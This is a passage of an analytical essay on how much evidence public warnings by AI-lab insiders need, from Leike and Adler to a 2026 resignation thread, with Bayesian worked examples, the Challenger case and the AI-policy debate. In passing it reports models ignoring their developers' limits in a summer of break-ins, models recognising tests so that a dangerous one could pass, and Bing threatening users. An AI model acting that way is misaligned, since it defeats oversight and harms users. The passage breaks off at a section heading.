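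Four days after Leike resigned, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that about half a dozen people familiar with the team said it had never received anything close to that share. Leaders had routinely rejected its requests for extra chips. One source, disagreeing with the others, said the trouble began before the attempt to remove Altman. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. It had already told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the group.

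The figure was hard to check. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing by July 2023. According to one of Kahn's sources, the company never told the team whether the promise meant 20 units every year, 5 units a year for four years, or perhaps 1 or 2 units in each of the first three years and the bulk in the fourth. The team lasted less than a year, so under the last schedule it could have received a single unit without OpenAI having yet broken its promise. Once OpenAI disbanded the team, however, it could no longer keep the promise to the people it was meant for.

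In July, a group of senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the commitment. The company replied that "we take our role in developing safe and secure AI very seriously", according to ITPro Today's *Senate Democrats Demand OpenAI Detail Efforts To Make Its AI Safe*. Altman was more definite in August, when he said the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company", as quoted in TIME's *Jan Leike*. This promise sounds larger but is easier to meet, because OpenAI can count safety work unrelated to superintelligence. Leike had by then joined Anthropic. Fortune (2024) names eight more researchers who left OpenAI after him, including its co-founder John Schulman, though people change jobs for many reasons.

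Leike's case is therefore a partial success for specificity. He complained, his former employer had already promised a specific number, and a journalist found people who could connect the two. The company responded by restating its promise but did not publish its records.

William Saunders gave outsiders less detail they could check. He had worked at OpenAI for three years and signed the "Right to Warn" letter, which he attached to his testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 17 September 2024. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he said there had been long periods when security weaknesses would have let him "or hundreds of other engineers" bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. He did not date or describe the weaknesses, and he attached no records of them.

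An investigator could test this by asking OpenAI for its access logs, security audits and repair records, and by interviewing a few of the hundreds of engineers. The public could do none of this, but Saunders had a good security reason to keep technical details out of a public hearing.

No official has publicly confirmed or refuted what Saunders said. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened limits on staff access to sensitive work, but linked the change to fears of foreign spying after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model. Saunders may have contributed to the company's concern, but there is no public evidence that he did.

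Saunders was much more specific about the remedy. He asked the senators for "a clear point of contact" for insiders, legal protection for those who use it, and outside testing of models before and after release. Senator Grassley introduced his bill to protect AI whistleblowers the following May. Several people had asked for such protection by then, so the bill cannot be credited to Saunders alone. But his testimony shows that a speaker can be general about the evidence and still give lawmakers a definite request.

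### Objections to named products

Steven Adler's case is useful for comparison because he gave both a general and a specific warning within a year. In January 2025, after leaving OpenAI, he called the race to build human-level AI a "very risky gamble", a remark Fortune (2025) reported alongside earlier departures of safety staff from the company. In October he wrote a New York Times essay about one product decision, Altman's plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica for adults.

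Adler led OpenAI's product safety team in 2021. In the condensed version of the essay in DT Next's *Moral hazard*, he recalls a text-based game built on the company's models in which, by one analysis, more than 30% of players' conversations were explicitly sexual. After months of debate, OpenAI banned erotic uses, partly because it had no good way to manage the risk to users with mental health problems. Altman has since said the company has mitigated such problems. Adler asked OpenAI to prove this with regular public reports, perhaps quarterly, that include earlier figures to show whether things were improving.

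OpenAI had released some figures just before the essay appeared. The company estimated that 0.15% of active users in a given week, or about 1.2 million of 800 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent (Zeff, 2025, *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*). It also said that an update had reduced responses falling short of its standards by 65% to 80% (OpenAI, 2025, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*).

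The first figure estimates how many users are in distress, while the second measures how often the model answers them badly. Neither shows whether users were better off than a year earlier, which is what Adler wanted to know. On 3 November, Georgetown Law (2025) criticised OpenAI for not describing its method in detail or committing to regular updates, and cited Adler's concerns. OpenAI had warned that future measurements might not be comparable with these.

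The product itself fared worse. OpenAI planned to launch its "adult mode" in December 2025, delayed it twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. As of September, it still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). This looks like a victory for Adler, but the reasons given in The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) came from many directions:

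- Models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios that engineers struggled to filter out.
- The system for estimating users' ages made mistakes about 10% of the time.
- OpenAI's advisers warned of unhealthy emotional attachments, which was also Adler's main worry.
- Some investors thought the product offered too little profit for the damage it could do to the company's reputation.

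The article does not mention Adler. *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'* (Nolan, 2025) shows that others had criticised the plan before he did. His essay may have strengthened the case of people inside the company, but OpenAI could easily have reached the same decision without it. OpenAI made no commitment in October to the regular reports he had actually requested.

Zoë Hitzig's resignation in February 2026 is harder for the critics to explain. She came closer than Coxon to everything on Forlini's list except leaked records. She objected to a named decision and offered alternatives. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* explains that she was concerned OpenAI would not keep its promises about how it used people's private conversations. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports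 that she did not consider advertising wrong in itself. One of the models she pointed to in her essay was MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative whose members decide case by case whether researchers may use their health data.

In May 2026, ChatGPT was still showing advertisements to some users of its free version. NAI, an advertising industry body, describes them as labelled and separate from the chatbot's answers, and notes OpenAI's statement that they do not influence those answers. This is not a concession to Hitzig and does not prove her wrong, because she was worried about what the company would do later, once it depended on the revenue. Her most detailed objection was still a forecast, and by her own account part of it could not be tested, because she told readers that ChatGPT might manipulate users "in ways we don't have the tools to understand".

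Politicians had noticed the issue before Hitzig resigned. On 22 January, six days after OpenAI announced the advertising trial, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published his letter asking seven technology companies how they would protect chatbot users from manipulation. Someone who saw only Hitzig's essay and some later political action on advertising could easily credit her with prompting that action.

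### Frances Haugen's records

Frances Haugen's disclosures about Facebook are the best-known example of what Lorenz means by "receipts". Haugen, a product manager, left the company in May 2021 after copying tens of thousands of pages of internal research and discussions. She gave records to The Wall Street Journal, Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The newspaper began publishing *The Facebook Files* on 13 September 2021, and she revealed her identity on television three weeks later.

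According to one internal slide, Instagram, which Facebook owns, made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The day after the newspaper reported this, two senators announced an investigation. On 27 September, Facebook paused work on a version of Instagram for children under 13. Haugen testified to the Senate on 5 October, and in November a group of state attorneys general announced their own investigation.

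The slide did not settle what Instagram does to teenagers. Facebook replied that the one-in-three figure referred to girls who already had body image problems, and that some of the research had involved only about 40 teenagers. Those were reasonable points about the statistics, but Facebook had to discuss its own research to make them, which it would not have had to do in answer to a bare accusation of irresponsibility. It also published annotated versions of two slide decks, which outsiders could compare with the newspaper's account.

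Haugen's role in the quick correction is also less clear than it seems. In May 2021, four months before the first article, 44 attorneys general had already asked Facebook to abandon the children's version of Instagram. Her records probably made that demand much harder to refuse.

The broader changes came slowly, even though the disclosure was unusually well documented. Dozens of states sued Facebook's parent company, Meta, in October 2023. The US Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act, lawmakers' main response to the problem, by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024. The House did not pass it before that Congress ended, so it had still not become law three years after the disclosure.

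### The cases side by side

| Warning | Detail given at the time | Who checked it | Within a week | Within a year | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haugen, September 2021 | Thousands of internal records | Journalists, senators, state officials | Senators announced an inquiry | Facebook paused its children's app; states investigated | States sued; Senate passed a bill that did not become law |
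| OpenAI's board, November 2023 | Lack of candour; no examples | A law firm, then lawyers in Musk's case | Altman returned | Hotline and new governance rules; Toner gave examples | Memo became known; Altman still in charge |
| Leike, May 2024 | Too little computing power, against a public promise of 20% | A journalist, using anonymous sources | OpenAI disbanded his team | Altman restated the promise for the whole company | No public accounts for the 20% |
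| Saunders, September 2024 | Long-lasting security gaps; no dates or records | Nobody publicly | No visible change | Whistleblower bill introduced | Allegation neither confirmed nor refuted |
| Adler, October 2025 | A named product and a request for regular data | Georgetown Law examined OpenAI's figures | No commitment to regular reports | OpenAI shelved the product for several reasons | Still no launch date in September 2026 |
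| Hitzig, February 2026 | A named decision, likely victims and alternatives | Outsiders can see the advertisements, not how OpenAI uses the data | No visible change | Advertisements still running in May | Less than a year old |
| Coxon, September 2026 | A general accusation, forecasts and a possible temporary ban | Colleagues confirmed his account of beliefs | Amodei and Altman called for pacing | Only three months old | Not yet known |

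On a count that favours the critics, three of the four specific warnings (Haugen's, Leike's and Adler's) achieved something, while Hitzig's specific warning and the three general ones did not. Even if detail made no difference, all three successes would fall among the specific warnings by chance about 11% of the time, because this happens in 4 of the 35 ways to choose three warnings from seven.

That calculation overstates what specific warnings have achieved. Leike won only a reworded promise, and Adler probably owes much of his success to engineers and investors. The seven cases are also not a fair sample, because people tend to remember warnings that had an effect, as Haugen's disclosures did. Many employees with good documents have presumably been ignored, and a list of famous warnings leaves them out.

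The speakers also had very different audiences. OpenAI's directors needed to convince staff who could leave and investors who could withdraw support. Saunders spoke to senators, who can demand records but have many other priorities. Haugen took the same material to reporters, Congress and a regulator within a few weeks, so even if Facebook satisfied one of them, it still had to deal with the others. Timing matters too. Leike posted his criticisms the same day Vox exposed OpenAI's exit agreements, when the company was already under unusual pressure to show that it treated safety staff well.

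Comparing Adler's two warnings avoids one of these problems, because his reputation and experience hardly changed between them. But the second came after months of lawsuits and news reports about chatbots and mental health, so even a general warning in October might have received more attention than his general warning in January.

### Cheap corrections and expensive ones

The cost of the remedy explains how companies responded at least as well as the amount of detail in the warnings does. OpenAI reversed its exit agreements within a week of the Vox investigation, the fastest success any AI insider has had, and rewriting a contract costs a company almost nothing. Facebook paused an app it had not launched, and OpenAI shelved a product that investors expected to earn little. But OpenAI kept its advertisements, which bring in revenue, and did not give Leike's team the scarce chips it wanted.

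Coxon asked for a far more disruptive change than any of these, a temporary ban on improving models, which would stop the work both companies' plans depend on. A leaked email might have forced Anthropic to discipline an executive or change a testing procedure, but it is hard to imagine one that would have made the company stop training new models. Specific accusations tend to call for smaller changes, since a single decision is usually easier to reverse than an industry's direction. We therefore cannot tell from these cases how much of the difference in results comes from the evidence and how much from the size of the demand.

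Detailed warnings may win small corrections, while general alarm may change what politicians and companies discuss. Coxon's thread fits this account fairly well, since Amodei and Altman both endorsed pacing soon afterwards, though neither accepted a ban. But Amodei had been moving towards pacing for months, so the thread may have affected the timing of his publication more than his opinion.

An earlier example shows that the order of events can mislead. In May 2023, the heads of the leading labs signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, which offered no evidence. Eight days later, Britain announced that it would host an international summit on AI safety. The statement surely helped make the summit seem urgent, but governments rarely conceive and agree on such an event in eight days.

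A detailed warning can also attract broad attention. Haugen's records led to a narrow correction and changed the wider debate about children and social media. Hitzig's experience shows that a detailed warning may achieve neither.

Former OpenAI staff may have had the most success through legal action. In April 2025, twelve of them filed a court brief supporting Musk's challenge to the company's plan to free its business from its non-profit parent's control. Fortune (2025) reports that one of them, Todor Markov, also made a specific accusation in a three-page declaration, writing that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the exit agreements. The following month, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control. The company credited discussions with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The brief may have helped, but when it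 was filed, officials with the legal power to obstruct the plan were already examining it.

### What research on whistleblowing has found

Scholars of whistleblowing have long suspected that a report's success depends on more than its evidence. In *Effective Whistle-Blowing* (1995), Janet Near and Marcia Miceli defined success as ending the wrongdoing, at least partly because of the report and within a reasonable time. They proposed, as a theory for others to test, that convincing evidence makes success more likely and that the organisation's dependence on the practice in question makes it less likely. The effect of dependence would help to explain why OpenAI kept its advertisements and gave up its exit agreements.

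Some of the best quantitative evidence comes from corporate fraud. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, a larger share than either auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission. In health care, where the government often pays people who report fraud against it, the share was 41%, compared with 14% in other industries. Insiders can provide information that official monitors miss, particularly when they have a reason to take the risk. But the study covers only frauds that were exposed, so it doesn't show how many good reports had no effect.

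*Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call et al., 2018) found that enforcement cases with a whistleblower ended in larger fines and longer prison sentences, and that regulators began proceedings sooner. This is roughly what the critics would predict, because an insider can tell investigators where to look. But whistleblowers may also be more likely to come forward about the worst offences, which would bring heavier penalties anyway. Jaron Wilde (2017) studied companies that employees had accused of financial wrongdoing and found that misreporting fell relative to similar companies for at least two years, which suggests that the accusations also changed the companies' behaviour.

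Most reports never reach a regulator, but those that stay inside companies can matter too. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch examined more than a million internal hotline reports from employees of American public companies. An increase of one standard deviation in hotline use, which is a typical difference between companies, was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over the next three years. The hotlines may have let managers fix problems early, or employees at well-run companies may be more willing to use them.

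Their most surprising result was that managers were about 48% more likely to substantiate secondhand reports than reports from people who had witnessed the problem themselves. People may pass on a secondhand story only when it seems serious or when several colleagues have told them the same thing, whereas a witness may report a minor personal grievance. The result therefore doesn't mean that hearsay is better evidence, but it is a good reason not to dismiss a warning merely because the speaker lacks direct proof.

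Sutskever reached a similar view after seeing lawyers challenge his memo in detail. He testified that secondhand knowledge can be very useful, but is "an invitation for further investigation". The managers in Stubben and Welch's data could investigate by interviewing staff and reading internal records, but most of Coxon's readers could not. A company or regulator can make good use of a lead that would be almost useless to the public, so how much detail a warning needs depends partly on who receives it.

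All of this research is seriously limited as a guide to AI warnings because it mostly concerns fraud, misconduct and breaches of company policy, where investigators have a rule to apply and a past event to reconstruct. Coxon was worried about a future disaster that could follow from lawful work. The studies give good reason to expect documents to help when an insider alleges that a lab has deceived investors or broken a safety rule, but they do not measure whether documents would make a forecast of catastrophe more effective.

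## How much proof to ask for before harm has happened

An investigator can use a company's records to prove that it skipped a safety test, but can't prove a forecast of something unprecedented that way. The only conclusive proof of Hubinger's warning would be the catastrophe itself, so anyone who waits for proof before acting on it has in effect decided never to act on it.

### What a forecast can have instead of proof

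Forecasts can still be well or badly supported. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) counts predictions, modelling, simulations and historical cases as evidence, alongside observed harm. For a warning like Coxon's, the most useful kinds of evidence are probably mechanisms, smaller incidents, test results and track records.

A mechanism is a step-by-step account of how the harm would happen. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes two historians of science on the ozone layer. Researchers predicted damage to it before anyone had detected any, and the prediction led people to check. A mechanism also lets people test a forecast in parts. Suppose a catastrophe requires five steps, and each has an 80% chance if the earlier ones happen. The whole chain then has about a 33% chance. Evidence that one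 step is certain would raise this to about 41%, and evidence that one is impossible would reduce it to zero. Coxon's critics were therefore right to want his reasoning spelled out, even though reasoning alone could not have proved him right.

Smaller incidents can confirm some of the steps. The summer's break-ins, for example, showed that models sometimes ignore their developers' limits. Such incidents are much weaker evidence about the later steps.

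Good test results are less reassuring now that models can often recognise a test, though bad results are still informative. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider "evaluation gap", in which a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the real world.

Many lab insiders were right about how fast AI would improve, but nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers quoted by Casper and colleagues, conclude that estimating the probability of such a risk "is not meaningful", because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". The lack of data is a good reason to distrust precise figures. But officials who decline to estimate the risk still have to decide whether to act on it, and doing nothing makes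 sense only if they think the risk is small or that nothing would help.

### How much a warning should change someone's mind

Probability theory has a standard rule for revising a belief in the light of new evidence. It uses odds, so a 5% chance becomes odds of 1 to 19:

*posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio*

The prior odds are the odds someone gave that the danger was real before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds they should give afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the danger is real, divided by the probability of seeing it if the danger is not real. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

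Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that a danger is real, and that an insider is twice as likely to issue a vague warning if it is real than if it isn't. Such a warning raises the odds from 1:19 to 2:19, or about 9.5%. A document that is twenty times as likely to exist if the danger is real would raise them to 20:19, or about 51%. The table also includes a sceptic who starts at 0.1%.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Reader who starts at 5% | Sceptic who starts at 0.1% |
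|---|---|---|---|
| One vague warning | 2 | 9.5% | 0.2% |
| The same warning, repeated by two colleagues who know nothing more | 2 | 9.5% | 0.2% |
| Three independent vague warnings | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 | 30% | 0.8% |
| One strong document | 20 | 51% | 2% |

Repetition adds nothing because the two colleagues would have repeated the warning whether or not it was true. Hubinger's and Marks's statements are partly independent. Each has his own expertise, but they share an employer and have probably seen many of the same test results and heard the same arguments. If each of their statements had a ratio of 1.2 once readers had heard Coxon's, the three together would bring the first reader's estimate to about 13%, well short of 30%.

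Even a ratio of two may be too high for a single resignation. If a company has 5,000 employees, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of leaving with a public warning even when there is no danger, the chance that at least one does so is over 99%. In that case, the mere fact that somebody at a large lab has warned the public is almost worthless as evidence. It is more informative to look at how many people warned, how senior they were and what they knew.

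The document's ratio of twenty also depends on which claim the document is meant to support. An email in which executives ignore a failed safety test might be twenty times as likely to exist if the company is negligent. But a company can be negligent even if AI never threatens humanity, so the same email might be only 1.5 times as likely if extinction is a real danger. The email would then raise a 5% belief in the danger to just 7%, less than the vague warning did.

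The lack of a document is evidence too, though often weak. Suppose a strong document would reach the public 20% of the time if the danger were real and 1% of the time if it were not. Its absence should lower a 5% belief in the danger only to about 4%. If those chances were instead 80% and 4%, its absence should lower the belief to about 1%. The first pair seems closer to the truth for AI labs, given the contracts their staff sign. Casper and colleagues also point out that lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, so some of the documents may never exist.

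### When a probability is high enough to act on

How much evidence to ask for also depends on what someone wants to do with it. Courts require more proof to imprison a person than to order them to repay a debt, and stronger measures against a future danger likewise call for more evidence.

Let *p* be the probability of the disaster, *L* the loss if it happens, *C* the cost of a measure and *r* the share of the loss that the measure would avert. Without the measure, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, the expected loss is *C* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L*, since everyone pays for the measure and some danger remains. The measure is worth taking when the second amount is smaller, which happens when *C* is less than *prL*. Dividing both sides by *rL* gives the threshold:

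*act when p > C / (rL)*

Suppose a disaster would cost $10 trillion. Again, the numbers are only illustrative.

| Measure | Cost | Share of the loss averted | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit of the leading labs | $150 million | 1% | 0.15% |
| Temporary ban that all leading labs obey | $1 trillion | 50% | 20% |
| Temporary ban that rivals abroad ignore | $1 trillion | 5% | 200%, so never |

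The reader who began at 5% should support the audit without any warning. One vague warning raises that reader's estimate to 9.5%, which is still too low for a ban, but three independent ones would be enough. The sceptic, who began at 0.1%, should reject the audit at first but accept it after a single vague warning raises the estimate to 0.2%. Even evidence with a ratio of twenty would leave the sceptic at 2%, far too low to support a ban. Two people can therefore agree on how strong Coxon's evidence is but disagree about whether it is sufficient, because one is considering an audit and the other a ban.

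The last row shows that more evidence of danger cannot justify a measure that would not work. Much of the argument about a ban is about *r*, and Coxon had no special knowledge of whether China or anyone else would comply.

An obvious objection is that anyone could demand any sacrifice by describing a terrible enough disaster, however poor the evidence for it. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Extinction, for example, would be far worse than a $10 trillion loss. If we value each of 8 billion lives at $10 million, *L* becomes $80,000 trillion, and the probability needed to justify the obeyed ban falls from 20% to one in 40,000. If we also count everyone who might have lived later, the probability falls practically to zero.

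This problem has two partial answers. A drastic measure may itself carry a small chance of catastrophe, for instance by handing the lead to a less careful developer, and a huge *L* adds just as much weight to that chance. People are also very bad at telling a probability of one in a million from one in a billion, so a decision that depends on the difference has no real basis. Neither answer is much of a reply to someone like Hubinger, who puts the risk above 10%.

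The comparison between measures still holds despite the objection. With the costs and effects in the table, the ban, if obeyed, needs a probability about 133 times as high as the audit does, whatever the value of *L*. The audit might also produce the evidence needed to decide about the ban, a benefit the formula leaves out.

### The Challenger teleconference

The best-known case of people demanding proof of danger before any harm had happened comes from a telephone conference on the evening of 27 January 1986. The space shuttle Challenger was due to launch from Florida the next morning, after a night when the temperature might fall to 18°F (−8°C). Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of its two booster rockets against the hot gas inside. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, wanted to delay the launch.

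The engineers had worried about the joints for months. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had warned in a memo, reproduced by the Online Ethics Center, that without a dedicated team to fix the problem "we stand in jeopardy of losing a flight". The cold made him more anxious because it stiffens the rubber O-rings that seal the joints. He later told the Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, that using a cold O-ring was like trying to shove a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. A stiff ring would take longer to seal the joint at ignition, and by the time gas got past it, the backup ring might no longer be able to seal either.

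Boisjoly's main evidence came from the coldest launch so far, in January 1985, when the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C). Afterwards, engineers found jet-black grease between the rings, a sign that hot gas had got past the first one. Someone on the call pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had leaked much more, and the others asked him to quantify his concern. "I had no data to quantify it," he testified, though he knew that conditions were moving "away from goodness". He had been trying to get data on the rings' resilience since October.

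Thiokol recommended not launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Thiokol's staff then left the call for about half an hour to talk among themselves. One executive told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, reversed the recommendation. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven people on board died.

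Lund explained to the commission that Thiokol normally had to show NASA that a booster was ready to fly. That evening, "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and they could not. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, saw a deeper problem with this demand, because five of the seals had held and a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong. The engineers were right that the launch carried a dangerous probability of failure, but they were trying to prove that failure was certain.

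They also had better data than they realised. The managers had compared only the flights with damaged O-rings, which showed no clear pattern by temperature. When the Rogers Commission included the undamaged flights, the pattern was obvious. All four flights at 63°F or below had O-ring damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest was about 1 in 300. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had done this analysis. It would not have given Boisjoly the probability of losing the shuttle, but it would have been a strong answer to the request for data.

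The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position at NASA's urging, against its engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer". It also found that the officials who made the final launch decision never heard about the engineers' objections and would very probably have stopped the launch if they had known all the facts.

After years of studying the records, the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that the Challenger disaster was "a mistake, not misconduct" (Vaughan 1997, *Targets for Firefighting Safety*). The managers had followed NASA's rules, which required rigorous quantitative arguments. By those standards the engineers' case against launching was weak, and all but two of the engineers agreed that their analysis was flawed. The same engineers had approved earlier launches despite O-ring damage, and each safe return made the damage seem more normal. Vaughan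 called this the normalisation of deviance. Feynman compared it to Russian roulette, because surviving one round does not make the next one safer.

Vaughan thinks, with hindsight, that the engineers' concerns and hunches should have been enough to stop the launch, even though a decision to go ahead required numbers. The threshold formula supports that view if the choice was between launching that morning and waiting. NASA could have launched in the afternoon, when forecasters expected 40 to 50°F, and a short delay does very little harm compared with losing seven lives and a shuttle. But Lawrence Mulloy, who managed NASA's booster project, saw the engineers' 53°F limit as a new rule for every launch and complained that it might ground the shuttle until April. He was weighing their evidence against a much more disruptive measure. A request to wait for one warmer day might have met less resistance,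 although even the afternoon would have been colder than the engineers wanted.

Coxon's defenders can find a lot in this story, including experts who turned out to be right without the data their listeners demanded. The comparison has serious limits, though:

- The engineers were worried about a particular part, in particular weather, on a particular morning. They could also point to 24 earlier flights, whereas nobody has ever built a superintelligence.
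- They gave their reasons to people who understood the hardware and could stop the launch. Coxon addressed the whole world, and most of his readers could do neither.
- Waiting for warmer weather would have removed much of the danger. If one AI lab stops, its rivals may carry on.
- Thiokol's engineers had never before recommended against a launch on its eve, so their objection was unusual and deserved more weight. Public warnings from departing AI researchers have become fairly common.

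Like other famous warnings, Challenger is also a biased example, because people remember it for having come true.

### The debate over evidence-based AI policy

Governments face the same problem with AI on a larger scale. Bengio and colleagues, who wrote their report with guidance from more than 100 experts, call it the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report does not recommend a policy. It found that AI systems could not yet escape human control in a lasting way, but it used evidence published before December 2025, so it could not consider the summer's break-ins.

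Some people in this debate want a high standard of proof. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, has argued that governments should depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI", meaning the dangers it adds to those of existing computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers take a more moderate position in *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024). They think "highly committal policy" should require evidence that meets "a high evidentiary standard". They do not define "highly committal", but if it means costly and hard to reverse, the threshold formula also implies a high standard for such policy.

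Casper and colleagues worry that people will use such calls for evidence to delay regulation, as tobacco and fossil fuel companies did for decades by asking for more research. AI companies also control much of the relevant evidence and can choose what to release. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes threatened users, and the company never published a report explaining which technical and management decisions had led to this. If regulators are allowed to act only on evidence that companies choose to publish, companies can delay regulation by publishing less.

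Casper and colleagues also criticise *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* for not disclosing that five of its seventeen authors had ties to AI or technology businesses. Readers should have known about those ties, but the ties do not make the argument wrong.

Casper and colleagues base their main proposal on a distinction between substantive rules and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, as a ban on an ingredient limits what food companies may sell. Process rules limit how developers go about it, often by requiring documentation, as nutrition labeling rules do for food. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, which help produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen measures, including registration of the most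 capable models, risk assessments by independent outsiders, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

One of the fifteen would require developers to document whether they have procedures for shutting down their models. Outsiders could then learn whether a lab has an unpublished plan without anyone leaking a document or first proving that the models are dangerous.

Casper and colleagues answer the complaint that fifteen requirements would burden developers by saying that the largest labs have already promised to do the most demanding of them. They answer the fear that process rules will lead to harsher ones by saying that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. The second answer is better, because a promise by OpenAI or Google is little guide to what a much smaller company can afford. They also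 overlook the risk of false reassurance. If models behave better when they recognise a test, a dangerous model could pass a mandatory assessment and be certified as safe. Their historical examples are mostly of governments that acted too late. Cases in which a feared harm never appeared would give a fairer idea of the downsides of early action.

The two camps have since moved closer together. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025), Bommasani, Arora and colleagues write that policy must be informed by scientific evidence but must "also facilitate the generation of" it. They suggest that when experts disagree about a kind of risk, policymakers should look for ways to get evidence faster. On that view, the gap between Hubinger's estimate of over 10% and Lambert's view that extinction is too unlikely to discuss is a reason to investigate, but it would not justify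 either a ban or doing nothing.

Governments could also decide in advance what evidence would trigger stronger measures. The newsletter Transformer describes "if-then commitments", which require a developer to take specified precautions if its model has a certain dangerous capability. People who disagree about whether the capability will ever appear can still agree on what should happen if it does, and a company cannot raise the standard of proof once the evidence arrives. But someone has to detect the capability, which is harder when models can recognise tests. The commitment also has to be binding, unlike the pledge to halt development that Anthropic withdrew.

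## How the public judged the warnings

Few people who came across Coxon's thread probably weighed it against a formal standard of proof. Most presumably saw a post or a headline and moved on, and the size of the reaction is a poor guide to what they thought of it. People can notice a warning without believing it, think the speaker is sincere but wrong, or believe the warning and still vote based on the cost of living.

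### What a view count measures

Axios put Coxon's post at over 110 million views on 9 September, a day after he published it. It soon passed 150 million, and by paddo's count it had reached 169 million on 13 September. X generally counts a view each time a post appears on a user's screen, even if the user doesn't read it, so one person can add several views. If each person saw the post three times on average, 169 million views would mean about 56 million people, but outsiders do not know the real average.

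Lichtenberg gives 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's post and roughly 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's in its first 48 hours. Coxon's post had over a hundred times as many views after one day as Sharma's had after two, and repeat viewing is very unlikely to explain a gap that large. But Lichtenberg goes too far when he writes that "over 100 million accounts on X" were telling us that extinction had become an acceptable subject in politics. One account can view a post several times, and the count also includes people who think the post is nonsense.

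People who follow AI news closely can overestimate how much of it reaches everyone else. The research firm Engagious ran focus groups on AI in July and August. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), most participants had not heard of the Hugging Face break-in.

### Why this post spread

More senior people had given much the same warning before Coxon. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely, and put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Coxon's argument and rank therefore can't explain why his post spread so much more widely.

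Timing probably helped Coxon's warning a great deal. ChatGPT had been out for five months when Hinton resigned, and Lichtenberg recalls that people mostly found AI astonishing then. Coxon wrote after a summer of break-ins. A day later, Evan Hubinger added a number, which in Axios' view made the warning "vastly more explosive".

Many Americans were also already angry about data centres, the huge buildings full of computers that AI companies depend on. According to trackers cited by Lichtenberg, opinion turned against them in February and March 2026, about when Sharma resigned. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first three months of that year. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates.

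People who blame AI companies for their electricity bills may be more willing to share accusations against them. This is plausible, but Lichtenberg doesn't test it, and people can oppose a data centre without having any opinion on superintelligence. The anger is also less uniform than some polls suggest. He cites two in which at least 71% opposed a data centre in their area, but the Annenberg Public Policy Center found 49% opposed, 21% in favour and the remaining 30% on neither side.

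Lichtenberg's less flattering explanation is the availability cascade, in which repetition itself makes a claim seem plausible. He pairs it with the information cascade, which can happen even if everyone reasons well. Suppose a warning is equally likely to be right or wrong, and each reader's private judgement of it is correct two times in three. Two people independently judge that it is right and say so, which raises the odds in its favour to 4:1. A third privately doubts it. Her doubt halves the odds to 2:1, so she should still lean towards believing the warning, and she endorses it too. Everyone after her also starts from 4:1 and endorses it, whatever their private judgement. After a thousand endorsements, the chance that the warning was wrong would still be one in five, the same as after the first two.

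Either kind of cascade would make the crowd's agreement poor evidence that Coxon was right. But if repetition persuaded many people who had not feared AI before, polls should show belief in the danger rising after 8 September.

### How many people think AI could end humanity

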